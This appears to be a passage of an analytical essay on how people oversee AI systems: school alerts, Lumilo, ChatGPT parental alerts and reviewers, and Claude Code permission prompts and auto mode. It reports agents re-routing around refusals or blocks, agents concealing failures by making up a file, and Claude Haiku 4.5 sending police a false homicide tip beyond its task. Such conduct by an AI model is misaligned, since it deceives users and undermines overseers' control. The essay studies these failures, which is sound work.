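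*Schools Are Using AI Surveillance to Protect Students*, a summary by the news aggregator Ground News, reports that school surveillance software produced more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. Nearly two thirds of them, or almost 800, turned out not to be threats. If all the others were real, precision was a little over a third, close to the strict setting in the table. A false alarm can also do much more harm than taking up ten minutes of a teacher's time. The same summary mentions a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee who was arrested after the software picked up an online joke, according to her mother.

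We can't tell from these figures how many students the alerts helped, or how many students in danger the software missed. Independent counts of either are hard to find. GoGuardian, which sells similar software, doesn't appear to have published comparable figures on false alarms. The figures come from programs that scan email and documents as well as chats. Students may confide more readily in a chatbot than in a school essay, so a larger share of an AI tutor's alerts could be real.

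### Directing a teacher's attention

The best evidence that software can help a teacher supervise a class comes from Lumilo, a pair of smart glasses for teachers whose classes use an AI tutor. Holstein and Aleven, who developed Lumilo with colleagues and teachers, describe it in *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (2021). A teacher wearing the glasses sees icons floating above students' heads. A red question mark, for example, means the student is unlikely to master a skill without help. The teacher can then call up the skills the student is struggling with and examples of recent mistakes.

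The researchers tested Lumilo with eight experienced mathematics teachers in 18 middle school classrooms. They randomly assigned each classroom to one of three conditions:

- The teacher wore no glasses and walked around as usual.
- The teacher wore simplified glasses that could show any student's screen from a distance but gave no analysis.
- The teacher wore the full version of Lumilo.

Students took a test, practised solving equations with an AI tutor called Lynnette for two lessons, and took another test. The analysis covered 286 students and excluded 57 who had missed at least one day.

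Students learned more when the teacher had the full version than in either other condition. The simplified glasses also helped somewhat, perhaps because students worked harder when they knew the teacher could see their screens. Since students learned even more with the full version, the analysis itself must have contributed. Holstein and Aleven show the gains in a chart but don't state an effect size, so it's hard to compare Lumilo with other ways of spending a school's money.

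The teachers' movements suggest that the full version worked because teachers spent much more of their time with students who had done poorly on the first test. These students gained the most, while those who had done well learned about as much as in the other conditions. In classes without the analysis, stronger students benefited more from the tutor than weaker ones, and the gap between them tended to persist.

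Teachers in earlier pilots needed only about 24 seconds per visit, often just to ask "So what should you do next?" At that pace, a teacher could visit a class of 30 students in 12 minutes, not counting walking time. With the icons, teachers could go first to the students who most needed help.

Teachers wearing the glasses could also use their own judgement. In one pilot, Lumilo signalled that a seventh-grader might be off task. The teacher knew this was unusual for the student, asked how they were feeling, and learned that their partner had broken up with them over the weekend. The teacher offered them a day off from mathematics.

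Teachers often used the examples of students' mistakes to question the software's diagnosis. In a follow-up study of ten classrooms with the glasses, Karumbaiah, Borchers and colleagues (2023) compared three signs of a teacher's attention: looking at a student, visiting them and opening their detailed data. Opening the data had the strongest association with learning. The study can't show that opening the data caused the learning, since teachers who do so may also be better teachers in other ways. But the association is a reason for companies to report how often teachers open chats, not just how many chats are available.

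But more information doesn't always help. Holstein and Aleven cite an experiment in which people who could see more of how a model made its predictions became worse at noticing its errors, apparently because they had too much to take in.

Lumilo's task was also easier than that of a dashboard for a modern chatbot, because Lynnette teaches one topic and its software can check each step of an equation. A chatbot discusses anything a student brings up, so the software has to infer from ordinary conversation whether the student is learning, stuck or being misled. Lumilo's trial measured what students learned, not whether teachers caught the AI tutor's mistakes, and there seems to be no comparable trial of the dashboards that schools now use with chatbots.

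## What do parents and company reviewers learn of a dangerous conversation?

A teacher who gets an alert from a school chatbot can usually read the chat, but a parent whose teenager uses ChatGPT can't. The parent finds out about a conversation on self-harm only if OpenAI's software flags it, a trained reviewer considers it serious, and a short notice reaches the parent's phone or inbox. In 2026, testers posing as teenagers in crisis talked to ChatGPT for up to an hour without triggering any notices, although OpenAI says much of the testing began too soon.

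### The path of a warning

OpenAI launched its parental controls in September 2025. The family of Adam Raine, a California high school student, had sued the company over his death a month earlier, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025).

Suppose a 15-year-old tells ChatGPT that she has been hurting herself. OpenAI will not alert her parents unless one of them has already linked an account to hers. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that either the parent or the teenager can send the invitation to link, but the other must accept it. Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian. If either person unlinks the accounts, the alerts stop.

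If the link is in place and the software flags the girl's message, it goes to OpenAI's small team of reviewers. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* says that if they see signs of acute distress, the company contacts the parent by email, text message and phone alert, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI first promised to make contact within a few hours, the security company Bitdefender reported. It has since committed to doing so in less than one hour, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

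The notice gives the type of concern and may suggest where to find help. It doesn't quote the teenager, and OpenAI's support staff won't give parents the transcript if they ask. The girl's mother may therefore learn that her daughter wrote about self-harm, but not whether it was about last year or tonight.

Since July 2026, OpenAI has also told parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, as Moon (2026) reported for Engadget in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. The company doesn't intend these notices to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. It is now adding notices for when ChatGPT ends a conversation, or suspends an account, over a serious concern about violence. Only typed conversations in the ordinary chat mode can trigger these newer notices, so voice threats would not. On its help page, OpenAI promises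 that a person reviews each case of self-harm or disordered eating before the parent is notified, but says only that the review may work differently for violence.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features. These switch on automatically for users who give an age between 13 and 17, or whom the company's software estimates to be under 18. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI also promised alerts about eating disorders, which started on 10 September. Alerts don't switch on automatically, because they still require a linked parent.

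Linked parents can control ChatGPT's features more than they can see what their child does with them. They can block ChatGPT at certain hours, make new chats start in study mode, and turn off voice, images, memory and the use of chats for training. Some of these restrictions are weak. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers from the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that a teenager could get around the blocked hours by changing the time zone on their device. During study hours, deleting "@study" from the start of a message brought back ordinary ChatGPT, which then completed every assignment the testers gave it. In *Not safe for kids*, Fried (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI says the study-mode workaround is intentional, because it designed study hours as a flexible habit, not a lock.

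### An hour without an alert

The institute's assessment, released on 7 October 2026, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. Its testers had run more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and half after. Only part of this work concerned parental alerts.

For a dedicated alert test, the testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history, linked each one to a parent's account and left the settings alone. They played four invented teenagers:

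- Amara, 14, who is suicidal and lives with an abusive father
- Priya, 13, who has depression and a history of self-harm
- Vivian, 17, who restricts her eating and has been in residential treatment
- Elise, 16, who purges and hides it from her family

Each conversation ran for a fixed time, from under five minutes to 45 minutes, or up to an hour for two of the characters. The testers made explicit disclosures within the first few exchanges and kept making them throughout. None of the parent accounts received an alert.

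The institute did receive four alerts in its broader testing. They came from two accounts registered to 13-year-olds, on which testers had run mental health prompts for weeks. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided beforehand which prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional.

| | New accounts | Older account, before the August launch | Older account, after the launch |
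|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of testing | Up to an hour each | 990 prompts | 450 prompts |
| Prompts that called for a crisis resource | Not counted | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts to the parent | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Time taken | – | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

Tech Times UK's headline of two alerts across 450 prompts makes the system look worse than it was on that account. The parent of the imaginary 13-year-old got one alert about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, both within the hour. A parent needs one quick alert about a crisis rather than 251 of them. Many of the prompts also concerned conditions for which OpenAI doesn't promise alerts.

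But neither alert came again, although the testers kept discussing the same subjects. A parent who had talked to the child after the first alert could easily have taken the lack of further alerts as good news. The alerts also left out when the conversation took place. The three-day delay on the earlier account is even more serious, because a teenager in acute danger may need help sooner.

The institute concluded from the difference between new and old accounts that alerts depend on accumulated history, not on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then writes about suicide for the first time may not trigger an alert. That would be an odd design, though requiring a pattern would reduce false alarms about song lyrics and dark jokes.

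### Did the testers start too soon?

OpenAI rejected the findings. It told the institute that parents can receive alerts only after accounts have been linked for about three hours, and told reporters that much of the alert testing had finished before the three hours were up. The company says it uses this time to confirm the parent's identity. In a statement to Tech Times UK, it asked readers to imagine what would happen "if we connected a teen to the wrong parent" or to someone with bad intentions.

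The institute rechecked its accounts and found that it had linked some for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its interpretation but didn't publish how many accounts fell into each group, and the strength of its evidence depends on those numbers. Suppose OpenAI's system works half of the time. If only four accounts had been ready to send alerts, the chance of getting none would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 16. With 12 such accounts, it would be one in 4,096. Getting no alerts from 12 accounts would therefore be strong evidence that the system works poorly, while getting none from four would reveal little about how well it works.

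The linking delay could also explain the pattern that the institute attributes to account history. The older accounts had been linked for weeks, so the delay couldn't affect them. The older accounts that produced alerts were also on a paid plan, while the new accounts were free, and the testers had already put hundreds of crisis prompts through those older accounts. Any of these differences might matter. A fairer comparison would link all the accounts a day in advance and give some of them weeks of ordinary homework questions before the first disclosure.

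The results are also harder to interpret because two of the four characters had eating disorders, and OpenAI only started sending alerts about those on 10 September. The institute doesn't date each conversation, but one screenshot, from a free account registered to a 16-year-old, is dated 17 September, so at least some of the relevant testing probably came after the change.

OpenAI's explanation doesn't cover some accounts that sent no alert even though their alerts should have been working. In giving it, the company also concedes a weakness, which is that alerts don't work immediately after setup. Parents could not have known this, because OpenAI added the three-hour figure to its help pages only after seeing the institute's draft. (The page on parental controls now gives the delay as "up to a few hours".) A parent is especially likely to set up alerts on the evening when something seems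 wrong, and the alerts don't yet work that evening.

Other products alert parents faster. When the institute tested AI mental health apps made for teenagers, explicit disclosures of the same kind led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. These apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, and families who sign up for them presumably expect such calls. Still, their speed makes it hard to argue that faster alerts are impossible.

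If no adult gets an alert, ChatGPT's reply may be the only help the teenager receives. Here the results were mixed. The institute ran the same 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource before and after the August launch:

| Share of replies that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
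| Encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

On suicide and self-harm, the share of responses that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. OpenAI replies that, in its own much larger data, users under 18 were shown more hotline resources during the same period. Both findings could be true, because OpenAI counts real conversations of every kind, while the institute tests a fixed set of difficult prompts. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen mode might not have caused the drop.

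More replies now mention a trusted adult, which is encouraging because it gives the teenager a way to bring in a supervisor whom the software hasn't contacted. But the decision is still left to the person in crisis, and Amara had told ChatGPT that she had no one else to turn to.

Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, the company it criticised, and from other technology companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press report. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* also discloses industry funding and says that the institute has complete editorial independence. This funding would more naturally tempt an evaluator to be lenient than harsh, so it doesn't help explain the severe rating. An advocacy group may have other reasons to want a striking result.

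### What earlier tests found

Common Sense Media found in an earlier assessment of ChatGPT that alerts often arrived more than 24 hours late. The two alerts that came within an hour in 2026 may reflect a real improvement, but two alerts are weak evidence.

A more systematic test covered dangers other than self-harm. Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, used an AI model to write prompts in the style of children and teenagers and refined the prompts automatically. People then entered them on a child's account while watching the linked parent's inbox for alerts. Conversations about physical harm produced the most alerts, and those about pornography and health produced some. Conversations about hate speech, fraud, malware and violations of privacy produced none.

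OpenAI never offered to warn parents about fraud or malware, so most of these zeros match what the company said the system would do. A parent who hasn't read the help page might still take an empty inbox to mean nothing is wrong. The alerts about pornography are harder to explain, because pornography isn't on the company's published list of reasons for an alert. Ersoz and colleagues could see only the inbox and the chat, so they couldn't tell whether a missing alert was due to policy, a high threshold or an email that failed to arrive. Their test also predates the additions of July and August 2026.

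The Family Online Safety Institute, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, ran its own test in November 2025. Zhu, in *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, used a simulated teenager's account and found problems with establishing a user's age, delays before restrictions took effect, risky content and purchases within the chat. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) points out that these results can't show how the current product performs. The delays resemble the later dispute over linking, because in both cases a parent could believe a protection was active before it was. OpenAI joined the Family Online Safety Institute (2026) the following June, so any later test of its products by the institute will be a test of a member.

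### How many parents are watching?

Parents receive alerts only if they have set them up. OpenAI's announcements and help pages don't include the number of families that have linked their accounts, so the closest available figure is for digital media in general. Spark & Stitch Institute's *ChatGPT’s New Parental Controls* cites a Family Online Safety Institute survey in which almost half of parents didn't use the parental controls available to them. Common Sense Media claims in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that most families don't understand or adopt such controls.

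The share of parents who use controls could well be lower for ChatGPT than for a phone or a television. A parent may be able to set up a device's controls alone, but ChatGPT's require the teenager to accept. The survey also counts parents who use any control, including those who limit screen time on a tablet and may never have heard of a chatbot alert.

Even with the more favourable figure, if 100 teenagers each have a conversation that ought to reach a parent, half of the parents have linked accounts, and the system catches 80% of the conversations it can report, only 40 parents hear about it. A perfect detector would raise that to 50. Persuading half of the remaining parents to link their accounts, without improving the detector, would raise it to 60. Recruiting more parents would probably help less than this, because the teenagers who refuse a link may include many of those with something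 to hide.

Some parents don't know that their child has an account to link. Education Week (2025) reports that Adam Raine's parents learned only after his death that he used ChatGPT. Even if the alerts had existed then, his parents would have had no reason to sign up for them. Other parents may be in a similar position, since a California State Assembly analysis cites research in which children reported many online activities at far higher rates than their parents perceived.

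A teenager can also avoid supervision by registering as an adult. The institute's testers opened several accounts with a stated age of 19 and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, writing like young teenagers about locker combinations, middle school homework and summer camp. ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13, yet the accounts never moved into the teen version. OpenAI says that its age estimate draws on several signals and can take up to two weeks, so the test may have stopped too early to see the change. Even if the estimate works as described, a 13-year-old could spend two weeks with weaker protections and would still have no linked parent afterwards.

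Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters, introduced parental controls two months after a mother sued over her son's suicide, according to The Independent. Like OpenAI, which was also sued, it chose its own measures. In August 2026, however, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those involving AI chatbots.

### When reviewers see the danger

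OpenAI's reviewers can see much more than parents can. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company deals with possible violence. Software flags an account or a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads the exchange and the conversation around it and looks for any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

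Software removes most harmless conversations before these reviewers see them, so real dangers make up a larger share of what they read than they do for the baggage screeners and tutors in earlier sections. This should make the reviewers less likely to skim. But no one reviews a conversation that the software fails to flag, even if a person would find it alarming.

Staffing also limits how many messages a company can flag for review. Suppose a million linked teenagers each send ten messages a day, and the software flags one message in 10,000. Reviewing the 1,000 daily flags at five minutes each would take 83 hours, or a full working day for ten or 11 people. If the software flagged ten times as many messages, the company would need more than 100 reviewers. These numbers are invented, but they show why it is hard for a "small team" to review everything that cautious software flags, particularly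 with a one-hour deadline that also applies overnight.

The Raine family's lawsuit raises the question of whether anyone acted on what the company saw before parental alerts existed. The parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from seeking help and advised him on his plans. Their complaint also describes messages that OpenAI's systems had flagged. His mother, Maria Raine, told NBC News that the chatbot knew of her son's plan and did nothing, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*.

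These are allegations in a lawsuit, and a software flag doesn't prove that a person read it. If nobody did, no human supervised those conversations, and the remedy would be to send such flags to reviewers. If somebody did, more reviewers would not have helped without a rule about whom to contact. The system that OpenAI introduced in September 2025 is meant to provide both reviewers and someone for them to contact, but it provides that contact only for families with linked accounts.

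OpenAI had reviewed and banned an account before the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, so review got further there than in most of the failures described so far. A ban is the strongest power the company has over a user, but it only stops the person from using ChatGPT. It can't stop an attack, and it prevents the company from seeing what the person writes next, unless they return under another name.

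To prevent violence, reviewers generally have to tell someone who can reach the user, but it is hard to judge from a chat whether to tell the police. OpenAI acknowledges that a user may never mention the target, means or time of an attack, and says its criteria allow for this. A low threshold would send police to the homes of novelists and angry teenagers who planned no violence, while with a high one, reviewers will sometimes only close the account of someone who goes on to attack. It would be unfair to judge their decision only by what happened later, since they may ban many users who never hurt anyone. But without figures on how many banned users the company reports to the police, and what becomes of the others, outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is sensible.

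The July 2026 extension closes part of this gap, because the parent of a linked teenager now hears about a ban for violent activity. A parent can search a bedroom, call a doctor or ask what is going on, none of which requires proof of an imminent attack. For adults, OpenAI offers Trusted Contact, which lets a user choose one person for the company to notify. It covers suicide but not violence against others.

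Users can also report harmful replies, but this route seems to work badly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up an account for an invented 13-year-old in Dublin, held conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, and reported harmful content through OpenAI's web form for the European Union. The group published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The form is separate from the review of flagged chats, so the test doesn't show how those reviewers perform. It does suggest that a teenager or parent who reports a dangerous reply can't count on an answer from the company.

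### The case for telling parents less

Ersoz and colleagues recommend that OpenAI alert parents about more subjects and send them a short summary whenever a child sees a safety warning. The objections to this are stronger than the test results alone would suggest. The main one is that if a parent is abusive, an alert that works could put the child in more danger than one that fails. Amara, one of the institute's own characters, has an abusive father, and the tester playing her wrote at one point that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him.

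Most parents are not like that, but a company can't tell from a chat which ones are. The same difficulty applies to less extreme secrets. A teenager may ask about contraception, a parent's drinking or their own sexuality, and have good reason not to want the question forwarded. Vaishnavi J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, notes that OpenAI has presented its policy as a balance between teenagers' safety, freedom and privacy.

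Wider alerting could also lead teenagers to avoid it. Those who expect their parents to be told can unlink their accounts, use a different chatbot or register as adults, which the institute's tests suggest is easy. A private conversation in which ChatGPT urges a teenager to talk to an adult, as it did in 94% of the relevant replies, may do more good than an alert system that the teenager has left. This concern is reasonable, but nobody has measured how many teenagers would leave.

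More alerts would tell parents more, but if a reviewer must check each one, more strangers would read what teenagers write. More of the alerts would also be false, as with the more sensitive settings for school alerts.

The strength of these arguments depends heavily on the subject. In most families, a mistaken alert about suicide leads to an awkward conversation, while a missed one may lead to a death. For a question about sex or a rude joke, a mistaken alert is more likely to do harm than a missed one. There is a good case for making the existing alerts on suicide and self-harm faster and more reliable before adding new categories, and for repeating them while the danger lasts.

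Teenagers should also know whether their parents may be alerted. On a linked account with alerts switched on, ChatGPT told one tester that it wouldn't contact her parents. This may be literally true, since OpenAI, not the chatbot, sends the alerts, but a 16-year-old probably wouldn't make that distinction. If her parents then received an alert, she would have reason never to confide in the chatbot again, and perhaps to trust her parents less.

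Letting teenagers choose who is told would answer some of the privacy objections. Adults who use Trusted Contact can pick anyone, but a teenager can link only to a parent or guardian. If a girl like Amara could name an aunt or a school counselor, a worried reviewer would have someone safer to tell.

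## Do adults supervise the assistants that act for them?

Adults who use an AI assistant at home usually have to supervise it themselves. This was easier when assistants only answered questions, because the user could read an answer before acting on it. An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, sending messages or filling in web forms. If an agent books the wrong flight, the user may first learn of the mistake from the confirmation email.

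*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three ways to divide decisions between a user and an AI agent, using a simulated assistant that sorts a person's inbox and calendar, gets them to the airport and finishes their travel plans. The instructions describe the participant's job as "like supervising a new assistant". Some participants allow or deny each action, and only they are in the loop in the strict sense. Others let the assistant do whatever it judges to fit the request, and it asks them only when it is unsure. The rest set standing rules in advance.

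### What a permission prompt shows

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Such requests, called permission prompts, often give the user little information for judging the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus, whose prompts by default read "Allow this action?" with no context. More often, the prompt shows the raw command on a single line.

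Even a user who understands a command may not know what it will do. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which gives this example, analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. Users' review of the agent's actions was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent had acted under automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both).

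Some users turn on automatic approval because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. At ten seconds each, 200 prompts would take more than half an hour.

Denying an agent's request doesn't necessarily end the attempt either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. This helps if the user objected only to the agent opening a particular file, but a user who objected to what the agent was trying to do may have to refuse it again in a different form.

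### What Claude Code's users do

The best data on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions. The study measured supervision in sessions and turns, and a session can contain many turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

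| What users did | Share of | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Claude run with no manual approval | Sessions | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Interrupted Claude while it was working | Turns | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

So experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. Neither figure measures what share of Claude's mistakes the users noticed.

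The figures also don't prove that people change as they gain experience. The study's charts cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February must have averaged about five a day. The most experienced users were therefore also very heavy users, who may have worked differently from the start.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Both figures cover only the prompts users saw, so they exclude every action that ran without a prompt.

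By June, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt. The share of prompts that users refused fell from 7% to 3%. It should have risen if, as one would expect, the rules removed mostly routine requests and left the more doubtful ones. The model may have improved in the meantime, or Anthropic may have counted differently, but there is no sign in these figures that users were saving their attention for difficult cases.

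### Two readings

In its February study, Anthropic interprets the figures as a change in users' strategy. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, they have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, but they are still supervising.

Many users may have stopped checking. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, rather than growing trust. Some people may then switch to automatic approval just to stop prompts they no longer read.

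The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for the first reading than it seems, because the study gives one interruption rate for all sessions together. Suppose experienced users never look at the 40% of sessions that run on automatic approval, and interrupt 15% of turns in the other 60%. If all sessions are equally long, the overall rate is 0.6 × 15% = 9%. The rate would be the same if they watched every session and interrupted 9% of turns in each. The first case is extreme, since people who approve each step have less need to interrupt, but many other mixtures of watched and ignored sessions would fit the data.

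People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with safety. When Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help. If the same 32% applied to experienced users, they would be supplying context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, according to the study.

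To choose between the readings, we would need to know what share of harmful actions users stop before the actions take effect. If experienced users stopped most of them, Anthropic's interpretation would be right, even if those users rarely approved individual actions. It would also help to know the interruption rate in automatically approved sessions alone, and whether interruptions come before or after the damage, since stopping an agent halfway through deleting photographs counts as an interruption even though some photographs are already lost.

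### Dangerous commands as a test

In its August article, Anthropic reports an experiment that measured part of this. It hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, but the researchers recorded whether the tester approved it.

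Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's auto mode, an automated check, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop resembles the effect of a long watch in the vigilance experiments. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and the article has no information on whether the researchers randomised when the dangerous command appeared.

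People may do better on their own computers, since the testers worked in an environment made for the study, with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its own product, which lets Claude work longer without interruption. Even so, with a catch rate of 13.6%, people could be several times more careful with their own files and still approve many dangerous commands.

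Data from real sessions support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so the risk in an ordinary session should be far lower. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

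Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, 13 times the rate at which they reject permission prompts. Many of these rejections are probably about what the user wants rather than any danger, as were most of the tutors' edits in the LearnLM trial. But people clearly don't approve everything an agent shows them, and they may find a plan in ordinary language easier to judge than a line of code.

All this undermines the idea that approving each action keeps users safe. The experiment tested only how people answer prompts, so it doesn't show whether experienced users who watch an agent at work intervene in time. The software isn't a complete substitute for a careful person. In Anthropic's March tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user authorised. Anthropic conceded then that the software was arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually reviewed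 every action. The developer Simon Willison agreed in August that constant confirmation doesn't lead to safe behaviour, but noted that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### Shopping, browsing and email

People who use coding agents differ from typical consumers in that they can often test the agent's work before anyone relies on it and undo a bad change afterwards. Anthropic warned in its February study that people may move away from step-by-step approval more slowly, or differently, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Someone who asks an agent to compare insurance policies may be in that position.

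Comparable usage figures for consumer agents are hard to find. The February study includes a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that other organisations and developers built on Claude, but nearly half of these were in software engineering and no more than a few percent were in shopping and other e-commerce. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. That figure is an upper limit, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes found human involvement where there was none. People were less involved in complex tasks (67% of actions) than in the simplest ones (87%).

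Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. The share could easily be higher for personal assistants, since people want them largely for sending messages and making bookings.

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that participants stepped in when an agent using the web for them made a mistake, kept repeating a useless step, or ignored a requirement, such as a $100 limit on shoes. Some hadn't thought to name a brand of toothpaste until they saw the agent choosing the wrong one. Others took over before a step they couldn't undo, particularly if earlier errors had forced them to repeat the task.

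This is encouraging because it suggests that ordinary users can, without training, supervise the parts of a task they understand and can see, such as whether the agent chose the right toothpaste. But participants who know they are in a study are probably watching the screen, whereas a consumer may start the agent and leave to make dinner. A shopper would also find it harder to notice that the agent had sent their address to the wrong company than that it had exceeded their budget.

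Many consumers no longer get approval prompts. Claude Code made auto mode the default on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps would follow within a week. In auto mode, software reviews each action and blocks the risky ones, and Claude then looks for another approach. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the software blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's published evidence for the change comes from coding, so it is unclear how well auto mode protects someone's inbox.

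### Does overseeing wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with use because "oversight degrades the overseer." They apply Bainbridge's irony of automation to AI agents, arguing that users who leave the work to an agent lose the skills they need to spot its mistakes. A beginner who relies on an agent from the start may never acquire those skills.

The decline could then reinforce itself. Developers often train and evaluate models using people's reactions. If they count each approval as a success, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Users would then find the agent's work even harder to check and would approve more of it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by making up a file they couldn't obtain. An agent that could predict what its user won't check could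 hide problems there.

The usage data fit only part of this argument. Experienced users interrupt agents almost twice as often as new users, which would be unexpected if experience simply made people passive. Fewer interventions also don't always mean that supervision has declined. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025 while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so they may have had less to correct.

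But the number of interruptions doesn't show how well people judge an agent's work. Someone given harder tasks could interrupt twice as often while noticing a smaller share of the mistakes. The fall from 17% to 5% in the August experiment is consistent with people tiring as they approve prompts, though they may recover after a night's sleep. To show a lasting loss of ability, researchers would have to test the same people months apart and compare them with similar people who hadn't used agents. Practice didn't noticeably help in the hidden-defect experiment with programmers, where frequent users of agents did no better than occasional users.

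People may also not notice when they start supervising less. In interviews with 12 regular AI users, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people could describe times when they had supervised less, but often hadn't realised it at the time. A user who doesn't notice that their attention has slipped has no reason to take a break.

The feedback loop is still a hypothesis, but the August figures are a reason to worry about it. Users approve 97% of all permission prompts, and the paid testers approved 86% of dangerous ones. If real users approve prompts as the testers did, an ordinary action is only about 1.1 times as likely to be approved as a dangerous one, so a developer who treated approval as proof of a good action would learn almost nothing about safety.

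Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often while a long plan is already under way. This difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation, since users who reject 39% of plans are evaluating at least some of them. The harder problem is that the agent may not follow its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

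### Seventy-two days

When neither a prompt nor an interruption stops a bad action, someone has to find it afterwards, which can take a long time even at a company with specialists and complete records. Late on the evening of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. No consumer was involved. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

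One of the pages described the murder and had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which Claude claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms in general. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly described agents that did more than they were asked to do without crossing any permission boundary.

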